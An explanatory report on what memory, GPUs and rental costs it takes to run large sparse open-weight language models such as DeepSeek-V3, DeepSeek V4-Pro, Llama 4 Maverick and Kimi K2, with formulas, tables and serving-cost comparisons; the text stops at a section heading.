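# Who can run trillion-parameter open-weight models

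## What it takes to run a large sparse model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China, and Meta in the United States, publish open-weight language models, the largest of which have a trillion parameters or more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open source models, whose developers also release components such as source code and training data, on terms that let anyone study and modify them.

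Anyone with enough disk space and time can download a trillion-parameter open-weight model, but running it takes far more memory than an ordinary computer has. A few simple calculations show how much more, and therefore who can run the model themselves and who has to buy access from someone with the hardware.

### Tokens, parameters and experts

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds. Engineers call this process inference. Each round uses the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

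In a dense model, every parameter takes part in producing every token. A sparse model, or mixture-of-experts, has most of its parameters in separate sub-networks called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, for example, has 384 experts, of which the router selects eight per token, plus one more that handles every token. Only 32 billion of its one trillion parameters are active, meaning they take part in producing a given token. A sparse model needs enough memory for all its parameters, but the amount of arithmetic per token depends on the number of active ones.

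### The memory rule

Most large models run on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI very fast. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and each has its own fast memory. Two common GPUs from NVIDIA, the largest maker, are the H100, with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and the H200, with 141 GB. A server is one machine, usually with eight accelerators, and a cluster is several servers on a fast network. A server also has ordinary memory (RAM), which is slower than the accelerators' memory, and disks, which are much slower than RAM.

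The memory that the weights occupy follows from one line of arithmetic:

bytes for weights = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Inference also requires working memory for each conversation and some overhead. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the total memory for inference at around 20% more than the weights alone. For a model with one trillion parameters, this rule gives the following.

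| Bits per parameter | Weights | Weights plus 20% | H100s needed | Eight-H100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 2.4 TB | 30 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 1.2 TB | 15 | 2 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 600 GB | 8 | 1 |

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, and therefore less precisely. Going from 16 bits to 4 lets one server run a model that would otherwise need a small cluster. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes a method that compresses weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy.

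Actual file sizes differ somewhat from the rule's estimates. The full release takes 610 GB, according to *Kimi K2.6*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that prepares compressed copies of open-weight models. The rule gives 500 GB for a trillion parameters at 4 bits. One reason for the difference is that, according to Unsloth, Moonshot uses 4 bits only for the experts and 16 for everything else. Unsloth's 2-bit copy takes 350 GB rather than the estimated 250 GB because it keeps important layers at 8 bits. The rule is good enough to estimate whether a model needs one server or four, but a model estimated to fit with 5% to spare may not fit.

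The working memory needs its own formula. While a model generates text, the server keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, so that it need not recompute them each round. This store is the KV cache ("key-value" cache). For one conversation, its size is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where a "head" is one of the parallel units that relate each token to the tokens before it. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) works this out for Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 327,680 bytes. A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB, and one of a million tokens takes 328 GB, more than four H100s hold. Newer designs shrink the constant. Kimi K2.6 uses one that DeepSeek introduced, latent attention, which stores a compressed version of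 the keys and values and which, by Patel and Singh's estimate, cuts the cache roughly tenfold against the original design. The cache still grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, and every user needs a separate one.

### The speed ceiling for a single user

To produce a token, the chip must fetch every active parameter from memory. For one user at a time, the fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic, and this sets an upper limit on speed:

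tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor, and on an H100 it is 3.35 terabytes per second. Patel and Singh calculate that this limits a dense model of 70 billion parameters to 24 tokens per second at 16 bits and 96 at 4 bits, so quantization makes the model faster as well as smaller.

At 4 bits per parameter, a dense trillion-parameter model and a sparse one with 32 billion active parameters both occupy 500 GB. For each token, the chip must fetch all 500 GB for the dense model but only 16 GB for the sparse one. If a single H100 had room for the weights, its memory bandwidth would limit the dense model to 7 tokens per second and the sparse model to about 200. Computation falls in the same proportion, from two trillion operations per token to 64 billion, because each active parameter requires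 two operations.

The other 484 GB has to be kept in fast memory rather than on a disk, because the router selects experts again for every token at every layer, and nobody knows in advance which ones it will select. A sparse model therefore needs as much memory as a large model, even though it does only about as much computation as a much smaller one.

Real speeds fall below this ceiling. The chip must also fetch the KV cache, which takes longer as the conversation grows. Splitting a model across several accelerators adds their bandwidths together, but the accelerators must then exchange results at every layer. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a fixed delay of 30 microseconds per exchange on a server with eight H100s under one common protocol. Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers, so with one exchange per layer, the delays alone would hold it below about 550 tokens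 per second, although eight H100s have the bandwidth for three times that. The paper also shows that adding accelerators beyond the number that maximizes speed makes a model slower.

The claim that a sparse model "computes like a smaller one" also holds only up to a point. An H100 can do around 3,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*. At that rate, the 64 billion operations for one token take about 20 microseconds, while fetching the weights takes nearly 5 milliseconds, so the processor is idle almost all the time. Operators therefore process many users' requests in a batch, so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that the economics without batching can be a thousand times worse. In a large batch,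 though, different users' tokens go to different experts, so the chips end up fetching most of the model. For this reason, Epoch AI warns against estimating the cost of a sparse model from its active parameters alone. Its rule of thumb is that a model that activates an eighth of its parameters has about the same economics, for short conversations, as a dense model half its total size.

### Four meanings of "run"

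According to an article in ACM Queue, running a model is "easy" only when cost, deployment and response time do not matter. People who say they can run a trillion-parameter model may mean any of four things, and hardware that works for one can be useless for another.

Getting any output at all is the least demanding goal. Disk space is the limit here, because programs such as llama.cpp, which is free, can read from disk whatever does not fit in memory, though this is slow. For Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, Unsloth expects under 1 token per second on a machine that is short of memory, while one with enough might manage 5 to 10. *Cacheable by Design* (2026) reports a test with a smaller sparse model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters. It estimates that each token requires reading about 12 GB, and the disk delivered about 2.4 GB per second, so the predicted speed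 ceiling was 0.2 tokens per second. The measured rate was 0.13 from a cold start and 0.44 once the machine had warmed up. Even at the faster rate, a 500-token answer takes 19 minutes, which may be acceptable for a question left overnight but for little else.

To use a model alone at a comfortable speed, a person needs enough memory for all the weights and enough bandwidth for the active ones. According to Epoch AI, 10 tokens per second was good enough a few years ago because people read at about that speed. For the model with 16 GB of active parameters, this requires at least 160 GB per second of bandwidth, far less than an H100 has. But this speed is less comfortable now that models often reason at length before they answer and agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) call on them repeatedly. At 10 tokens per second, a task that takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning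 lasts more than half an hour. For long prompts, arithmetic speed is a further limit, because the machine processes the whole prompt in parallel before the first word of the answer appears.

Serving many users requires memory for their caches, enough computing power for the whole batch, and fast links between accelerators. *MosaicKV* (2026) reports that with eight simultaneous conversations of 128,000 tokens, the caches of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters take 128 GB, eight times as much as its weights. The weights of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 take 610 GB, so eight H100s, which hold 640 GB, have only 30 GB left for everything else. Eight H200s have more than 500 GB left, enough for a dozen long conversations if each takes 42 GB, as with Llama 3 70B, and for more if the cache is compressed.

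Network speed matters once a model spans more than one server. Pope told Patel that links between racks, the cabinets that hold accelerators, are typically about eight times slower than the links inside one, which is a poor match for a model that sends each token to experts on many chips. Reading from disk does not work for serving many users at once. In the Qwen3 test, *Cacheable by Design* found that throughput fell to 0.087 tokens per second with 32 simultaneous requests.

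Fine-tuning, finally, means training a model further on new data to adapt it to a task or change its behaviour. Memory is again the limit, and full fine-tuning needs more of it than inference because it stores a correction for every parameter and some running statistics as well as the weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, Solaiman and colleagues give 405 GB for the weights at 8 bits, 810 GB at 16 bits, and 3.25 TB for full fine-tuning. At the same ratio, full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model would take about 8 TB, or the memory of a hundred H100s. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. A variant does the same with the original weights quantized. These methods can reduce performance somewhat, and the original weights still have to fit in memory, but the requirements are much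 closer to those of ordinary inference. Fine-tuning also takes suitable data and people who know how to do it.

### Available and accessible

Solaiman and colleagues call a model available once its developer has released it, but accessible only to people who have what they need to use it. They divide access into three parts: resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skills, software and interfaces) and utility (whether the model is good enough for the purpose, for instance in the user's language). At the early-2025 price they give, about $25,000 per H100, the accelerators needed to run Llama 3.1 405B at 8-bit precision cost at least $200,000, excluding the servers.

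Self-hosting here means running a model on machines that one owns or rents, and so controls. The alternative is to pay a host, or inference provider, which runs the model and sells access by the token. A host makes the model accessible to people without hardware, but it also decides which version to run and can monitor requests or block users. Self-hosting removes the host's controls and leaves only the safeguards that the developer trained into the model, which Solaiman and colleagues note can be overridden by fine-tuning.

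Arguments about these models often involve five kinds of actor. An individual has a desktop computer and perhaps a few thousand dollars to spend. A university or small firm can buy or rent a server, but may struggle to keep it in full use. A large organisation can run several servers or a cluster for its own staff and products. A host also has clusters, but uses them to serve other people's requests, which it can process in large batches to lower the cost of each token. A state can buy on the same scale or larger, and can also restrict what the others may buy or publish.

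Renting GPUs makes it harder to draw a line between who can and can't run a large model. In early 2025, the lowest price that Solaiman and colleagues found on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running models, was $8.25 per GPU per hour. Eight GPUs at that rate cost $1,584 a day. Most individuals couldn't afford that all year, but many could afford it for an afternoon.

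## DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2: cheap to train, costly to serve

Between December 2024 and July 2025, three developers released sparse models that few people had the hardware to run. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, in December. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion, in April, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, with one trillion, in July. Newer models have since replaced all three, but DeepSeek published enough figures to compare what a large sparse model costs to train with what it costs to serve.

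### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training it took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text took 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant, took only 5,000. Assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, DeepSeek put the total training cost at $5.576 million.

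Sparsity accounts for much of the low figure, because the arithmetic for each training token depends on the number of active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest dense model, needs 11 times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits and arranged the work so that the chips could compute and exchange data at the same time.

DeepSeek says that the bill excludes earlier research and trial runs with different architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, since it is calculated by multiplying GPU hours by a rental price. The bill is far below the price of buying the GPUs. The training cluster had 2,048 H800s, and at $25,000 each, the early-2025 price of an H100, that many GPUs would cost about $51 million.

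DeepSeek paid for training once. Anyone can download the weights for free but still has to pay for hardware to run the model.

### Separate machines for reading and writing

DeepSeek trained V3 mostly at 8 bits per parameter, and at that precision the weights take about 671 GB. A server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory, and the cloud company Verda found that models above 600 billion parameters do not fit on one, even at 8 bits. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, which is enough. DeepSeek recommends a much larger system so that it can serve many users quickly and cheaply.

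DeepSeek uses one group of accelerators to read prompts and another to write answers. Arithmetic speed limits how fast the accelerators can read, while memory bandwidth limits how fast they can write. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025), an analysis for the German company Aleph Alpha, explains that when the same machines do both jobs, every new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. With separate groups, the reading group builds the KV cache for the prompt and passes it to the writing group, which uses it to write the answer.

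In 58 of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, a router chooses among 256 experts, and one shared expert handles every token. The smallest group for reading prompts has 32 GPUs in four servers. Each GPU holds eight of the 256 experts from every such layer, plus a copy of a busy one. The smallest group for writing responses has 320 GPUs in 40 servers, and each GPU holds one expert per layer. Of these GPUs, 256 hold the original experts, and the other 64 hold the shared expert and copies of busy ones.

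The two groups together have 352 GPUs. At DeepSeek's figure of $2 per GPU-hour, renting them costs about $16,900 a day, or $6.2 million a year, which is more than the model cost to train. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* acknowledges that a unit of this size "might pose a burden for small-sized teams", and DeepSeek expected better hardware to solve the problem.

### Why spreading the experts lowers the cost

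The deployment uses 320 GPUs to generate text, although eight larger ones can hold the model. One reason is that batching saves less in a sparse model than in a dense one. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so while few users are batched together, each new user mostly adds to the expert weights the accelerators must fetch.

Mazurek and Schreiber work out how quickly the overlap grows. The router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so any given expert has a 1 in 32 chance of handling it, if the router uses all experts equally. With N tokens in the batch, the expected number of different experts needed in a layer is

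256 × (1 − (31/32)^N)

Each expert takes about 44 MB at 8 bits, and every round also uses about 17 GB of other weights. The table uses these figures to compare DeepSeek-V3 with a hypothetical dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic per token.

| Conversations in the batch | Experts needed per layer | Weights fetched per round | Weights fetched per token | Per token, dense model with 37 billion parameters |
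|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 37 GB | 37 GB | 37 GB |
| 8 | 57 | 164 GB | 20 GB | 4.6 GB |
| 32 | 163 | 434 GB | 14 GB | 1.2 GB |
| 128 | 252 | 660 GB | 5.2 GB | 0.29 GB |
| 1,024 | 256 | 671 GB | 0.66 GB | 0.04 GB |

With 32 users, the dense model fetches a thirty-second as much per token as it does with one user, while DeepSeek-V3 still fetches more than a third of its own single-user amount. Beyond about 128 users, nearly every expert is already in use, so further users add almost nothing to the total fetched. Even then, DeepSeek-V3 needs 18 times as many users as the dense model to reduce fetching per token to the same level. Real routers do not use all experts equally. Mazurek and Schreiber found that a batch of 32 ran faster on their own machines than they had predicted, and they attributed this to fewer experts being active.

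*The qs Inequality* (2026) states this as a general rule. For a batch of B tokens, a dense model uses each fetched weight B times, but a sparse model that routes each token to k of E experts uses each expert's weights only B × k ÷ E times. In DeepSeek-V3, a batch of 1,024 gives each expert 32 tokens on average. DeepSeek reports that its experts usually handle up to 256 tokens at once when generating text, and that fetching from memory is the bottleneck even then. Giving every expert 256 tokens would take 8,192 simultaneous conversations.

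Each of those conversations also needs a cache in memory. DeepSeek's latent attention reduces the cache to 70 KB per token, so the average conversation in its service, which was 4,989 tokens long, needs about 350 MB. A server with eight H200s has room for about 1,300 such caches after loading the weights, while 8,192 conversations need 2.9 TB. An operator can add accelerators to get this memory, and because they can all share one copy of the experts, most of the added memory is available for caches.

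Spreading the experts also makes each round faster. If eight accelerators share the model and the batch is large, each fetches about 82 GB of expert weights per round, which takes 24 milliseconds at the bandwidth of an H100. In DeepSeek's writing group, each fetches one expert per layer, or 2.6 GB in total, in less than a millisecond. The operator can therefore serve more users without the slower answers that larger batches usually cause. DeepSeek gives these two reasons for spreading the experts in its own account of the system, which DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces.

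The drawback is network traffic. At each of the 58 layers with experts, the system has to send every token's data to nine experts, often on other servers, and collect the results. Mazurek and Schreiber estimate that this takes about nine times as much communication as the usual alternative, tensor parallelism, which splits each block of weights across the chips. By their figures, links between servers are also much slower than links inside one, at 50 GB per second for a common network compared with 450 for the connections within an H100 server. DeepSeek reduces the traffic between servers by training the router to use experts on at most four servers for any one token. It can also split a batch in two, so that the chips process one half while the other half's data travels.

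Uneven demand for experts also slows serving, because the whole group of GPUs has to wait for the most heavily loaded one. DeepSeek therefore tracks which experts are busiest and periodically updates which ones it duplicates, for example every ten minutes.

### One day of DeepSeek's service

In March 2025, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of serving V3 and R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture. DeepSeek used 278 servers at peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight H800s, according to DeepSeek AI Insights. At $2 per GPU hour, the day cost $87,072. The models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, or nearly two million output tokens per second. The trade publication The Decoder reports that 56.3% of the input had already been processed and cached, which avoided much of the work of processing it again.

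DeepSeek then calculated what it would have earned at R1's prices. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists those prices as $2.19 per million tokens of output, $0.55 for new input and $0.14 for cached input. Revenue would have been $562,027, about two-thirds of it from output. Profit would have been 545% of cost, or 85% of revenue.

This margin was theoretical because DeepSeek did not charge those prices for most of what it served. V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and the app were free, and the company gave discounts at night. DeepSeek said that its actual revenue was "substantially lower", according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. The cost figure of $87,072 is exactly the average number of servers multiplied by the assumed rent, so it leaves out research, training and staff.

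The cost per token matters more than the margin in determining who can serve such a model. Even assigning the whole cost to output tokens, DeepSeek spent only $0.52 per million. The figure was that low partly because DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, when fewer people used the service. Keeping all 278 servers on the service for the full 24 hours would have cost $106,752, or 23% more, and an operator without a research programme may have to pay for those idle hours.

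### What a smaller operator can copy

The software was a barrier only briefly. By May 2025, the developers of SGLang, a free program for serving models, had rebuilt DeepSeek's system on 96 H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per server with 2,000-token prompts. This was close to DeepSeek's own throughput and up to five times that of plain tensor parallelism. It estimates the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model.

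So others could achieve DeepSeek's low costs, and on fewer GPUs than the original layout required. But at about $2 per GPU hour, a server costs $0.20 per million tokens only if it generates 22,300 tokens every second of the day. If demand fills half of that capacity, the cost per token doubles.

The gap is much bigger for a small firm. If it rents one server with eight H200s, again at $2 per GPU hour, to run DeepSeek-V3 for its own staff, it pays $384 a day. If the staff generate five million tokens a day, each million costs $77, or 35 times what DeepSeek charged for R1's output. More hardware would only raise the bill, because the firm has too few users. A firm may still choose to pay this to keep its data in-house or to change the model, but it can't expect to save money. Hosting companies can run the model at a lower cost per token because they pool the demand of many such customers.

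Guaranteeing a minimum speed puts small operators at a further disadvantage. A large batch lowers the cost but slows each answer, so an operator that makes this guarantee has to limit the batch size. Mazurek and Schreiber find that the limit is tighter for smaller installations, which they call "a natural advantage" for large ones. They ran their tests on 32 H100s, which they consider a reasonable set-up for a large enterprise to maintain. Once the batch passed 1,024 requests, the caches no longer fitted in memory, the system began to drop conversations from the accelerators, and total output stopped rising.

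Better hardware has helped, as DeepSeek predicted. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has measured R1's speed and cost on the H100 and H200, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. At 50 tokens per second for each user, its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives a cost of $4.38 per million tokens, counting both input and output. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives $0.34, although the H200 costs only 4% more to rent at the prices used. The main reason is probably the H200's larger memory, which leaves much more room for caches. The gap narrows from about 13 times to about two if users will accept slower answers. At the highest throughput measured on each GPU, a million tokens would cost about $0.24 on the H100 and $0.11 on the H200.

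Software progress also helps large operators. The developers of vLLM, another free serving program, report that improvements raised DeepSeek's throughput from about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens per second per H200 in multi-server installations.

### One server for Maverick, two for Kimi K2

Meta designed Maverick to be easier to deploy. Only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters are active for each token. Layers with experts alternate with dense ones, and the router sends each token to one of 128 experts in addition to a shared expert. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) says that Maverick can run on a single server of H100s "for easy deployment", or across several "for maximum efficiency". By the memory rule, running it on one server requires compressed weights. At 16 bits, the weights would take 800 GB, more than the server's 640 GB. At 8 bits, they take 400 GB, which leaves 240 GB for caches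 and everything else.

Meta released a smaller model on the same day, Llama 4 Scout, which also has 17 billion active parameters but only 109 billion in total. At 4 bits, Scout fits on one H100 while Maverick would need three, though both do about the same amount of arithmetic per token. Meta also previewed a far larger model, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Behemoth was still in training, and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists only Scout and Maverick as open-weight releases.

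Moonshot's Kimi K2 has nearly the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, but with more experts in each layer. It has one trillion parameters in total, of which only 32 billion are active. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, so by that measure Kimi K2 took about a tenth less compute to train than DeepSeek-V3, even though it has about 50% more total parameters.

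The extra parameters still have to fit in memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take 1 TB. According to vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide*, which draws on Moonshot's own instructions, the smallest practical unit is 16 H800s, or two servers, for conversations of up to 128,000 tokens. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide*, for an update that September, also gives 16 GPUs, but these are H200s and the conversations can be twice as long. Eight H200s could hold the weights but would have only about 130 GB left for everything else.

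| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights | Smallest recommended hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 671 GB at 8 bits | 32 H800s for reading and 320 for writing (eight H200s can hold it) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 400 GB at 8 bits | 8 H100s |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 1 TB at 8 bits | 16 H800s |

In the last column, Moonshot's 16 GPUs and Meta's eight are enough to run the model for a modest number of users, whereas DeepSeek's 352 are meant for a public service. Within weeks of Kimi K2's release, the SGLang developers had set it up for that purpose too, on 128 H200s. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) names slow communication between servers and uneven demand for experts as the main difficulties, as with DeepSeek-V3. Mazurek and Schreiber expect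 Kimi K2 to be somewhat more expensive to serve than DeepSeek-V3 on the same machines, mainly because its weights leave less memory for caches, which forces smaller batches.

Moonshot AI soon halved the hardware requirement by storing the weights in fewer bits. Its *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*, for a later reasoning version with 4-bit weights, lists eight H200s as the smallest deployment unit. People have since run another successor, Kimi K2.5, on desktop machines.

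### The comparison with dense models

Large dense models were already hard to run before these releases. Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on eight H100s at 16 bits, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta split it across 16 GPUs in two servers. Kimi K2 needs the same number of GPUs at 8 bits. By the memory rule, a dense model with 671 billion parameters would need as much memory as DeepSeek-V3.

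DeepSeek-V3 does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 37 billion parameters, but its weights need 18 times as much memory. The dense model's weights take 37 GB at 8 bits and fit on one H100 with more than half the memory to spare. In return for the extra memory, DeepSeek-V3 is likely to be a much better model. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (88.5% against 88.6%), and beat it on MATH-500, a set of math problems (90.2% against 73.8%).

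Serving a model takes memory for its cache as well as its weights, and DeepSeek-V3 needs less cache memory than Llama 3.1 405B. Llama's cache takes 516 KB per token, according to Mazurek and Schreiber, over seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. With both models at 8 bits, DeepSeek-V3's weights take 266 GB more, but Llama's larger caches cancel out that difference once the service holds five conversations of 128,000 tokens. The saving comes from latent attention rather than from sparsity, so a dense model could have it too.

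How much faster the sparse model runs depends on the number of users. For one user, DeepSeek-V3 fetches 37 GB of weights per token and the dense Llama 3.1 405B fetches 405 GB, so DeepSeek-V3 can be up to 11 times as fast on the same hardware. In very large batches, arithmetic limits the dense model's speed, and DeepSeek-V3 is again much faster because it needs far less arithmetic. But with about 30 to 130 simultaneous users, each in a 5,000-token conversation, the two models fetch roughly the same amount of data per round, including caches. A university department or medium-sized firm could easily fall within that range, and would then gain little speed from sparsity.

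## DeepSeek V4-Pro: a trillion-parameter model on one rented server

Kimi K2, with one trillion parameters, needed two servers when Moonshot released it in July 2025. Nine months later, DeepSeek released V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and fits on one server. *DeepSeek v4*, the cloud company Lambda's introduction to the model, calls it the largest open-source model at the time. Even a small firm can rent such a server by the hour, but it will rarely keep the server busy enough to match a hosting company's prices.

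### The April release and its revisions

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters. DeepSeek released it on 24 April 2026 together with V4-Flash, a smaller model with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Both have the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and redistribution.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains that both models store their experts' weights in 4 bits. DeepSeek simulated the rounding during post-training, so the models adapted to the lower precision before release. The 4-bit files are therefore the original version, not a copy that someone compressed later with some loss of quality.

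DeepSeek has since revised both models. According to its *Change Log*, V4-Flash-0731, from 31 July, has the same architecture and size as the April version and differs only in its post-training. On 13 August, DeepSeek (2026) replaced the V4-Pro preview with the official release, V4-Pro-0813. V4-Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 12.8 to 62.7, but its hardware requirements barely changed. The new files include a small module for speculative decoding, in which the module predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once.

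On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters and a new architecture that activates 8 billion of them to read a token and 16 billion to write one. DeepSeek reports that the model beats V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed. It has also published the model's weights, which would take about 276 GB at 4 bits by the memory rule, less than a third of what V4-Pro needs. In October, DeepSeek released a revision, V4.1-Flash-1017. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reports that the revision finishes tasks faster and gives shorter answers, which makes each task cheaper even if the price per token stays the same.

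### Which servers can hold V4-Pro

At 4 bits per parameter, the memory rule gives 800 GB for V4-Pro. The April files take 865 GB because the parts outside the experts use 8 bits per parameter. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that the August files take 893 GB. The table compares both sizes with the memory of four kinds of server. The B200 is a newer NVIDIA GPU with 179 GB of memory, according to the cloud company Vultr. The MI355X is a competing GPU from AMD.

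| Server | Memory | Left after April weights | Left after August weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 225 GB short | 253 GB short |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 263 GB | 235 GB |
| Eight B200s | 1,432 GB | 567 GB | 539 GB |
| Eight MI355Xs | 2,304 GB | 1,439 GB | 1,411 GB |

V4-Pro therefore needs two servers of H100s but only one server of any of the newer chips. The KV cache can't use all of the remaining memory, because vLLM by default keeps a tenth of each GPU's memory free as a safety margin. With the August weights, that leaves about 120 GB for caches on the H200s and 400 GB on the B200s.

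These amounts can hold a lot of text because V4 has a very small cache. Each layer keeps the last 128 tokens in full and compresses the older ones. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and use only the 512 most relevant entries. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use them all. vLLM calculates that the cache for a million-token conversation takes 9.62 GiB (10.3 GB) at 16 bits per number, and about half that at the precision vLLM uses in practice. A model built like V3.2, DeepSeek's previous release, would need 83.9 GiB at 16 bits.

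The eight B200s therefore have room in theory for more than 70 conversations of a million tokens, but in practice they hold far fewer. Together AI, a model-hosting company, at first had room for only 1.2 million tokens in total on one such server, because its software stored the uncompressed recent tokens from every point in a conversation. Keeping only those it was likely to reuse raised the capacity to 3.7 million tokens. That is enough for three conversations of a million tokens, or about 740 of the 5,000-token conversations typical of DeepSeek's service in 2025.

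Duplicated weights also take up memory. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro* recommends a set-up for eight H200s in which every GPU has its own copy of the parts outside the experts, and it limits conversations to 800,000 tokens to save memory. An NVIDIA recipe for the same hardware allows the full million. vLLM also gives measurements for V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910B4 chips, which have 64 GB each. The model takes four servers with 32 chips in all, and its weights fill about 1,300 GB. That is about 50% more than the size of the model files, mainly because each server needs its own copy of the shared parts.

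V4-Flash is much easier to accommodate. Its April weights take 160 GB, according to Machine Herald (2026), which credits the figure to Willison.

| GPUs | Memory | Left after V4-Flash weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two H100s | 160 GB | nothing |
| One B200 | 179 GB | 19 GB |
| Two H200s | 282 GB | 122 GB |
| Four H100s | 320 GB | 160 GB |
| Two B200s | 358 GB | 198 GB |
| Four H200s | 564 GB | 404 GB |

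A single B200 falls just short, since vLLM's safety margin would take 18 of its 19 spare gigabytes. Two H200s are enough for a small team. Owners of desktop machines have also run V4-Flash. In *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, one of them calls it feasible for a single user but finds that simultaneous requests quickly become a bottleneck.

V4-Pro and V4-Flash are both fast when serving one user. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* reports 199 tokens per second for V4-Pro on eight B200s, falling only to 180 when the conversation reaches 900,000 tokens. V4-Flash reached 266 tokens per second on four H200s.

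### What a token costs on a rented server

The cost of a token follows from the server's rent and its speed:

price per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

Suppose a server with eight GPUs rents for $27 an hour, or about $3.40 per GPU. A year's rent is about $237,000. The table applies the rule to four speeds.

| Output tokens per second | Example | Cost per million output tokens |
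|---|---|---|
| 20 | One user at a slow but readable speed | $375 |
| 199 | One user at full speed on eight B200s | $38 |
| 2,000 | 100 users at 20 tokens per second each | $3.75 |
| 4,670 | 128 users at 36 tokens per second each | $1.61 |

The last speed comes from LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), which measured it per server on a pair of H20 servers. The H20 is a slower chip that NVIDIA makes for the Chinese market. The speed covers only writing answers, and reading prompts takes additional machine time. In the same tests, one server read up to 8,450 tokens per second. At that speed and $27 an hour, reading adds $0.89 per million input tokens.

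The cost is proportional to the rent, and rents vary widely. At the $8.25 per GPU-hour that Hugging Face charged in early 2025, every figure in the table would be 2.4 times as high. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that the very largest owners spend $1.22 per GPU-hour on an H200 and $1.73 on a B200, including the purchase. Eight B200s would cost such an owner $13.84 an hour, about half the rent assumed here.

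### When self-hosting breaks even

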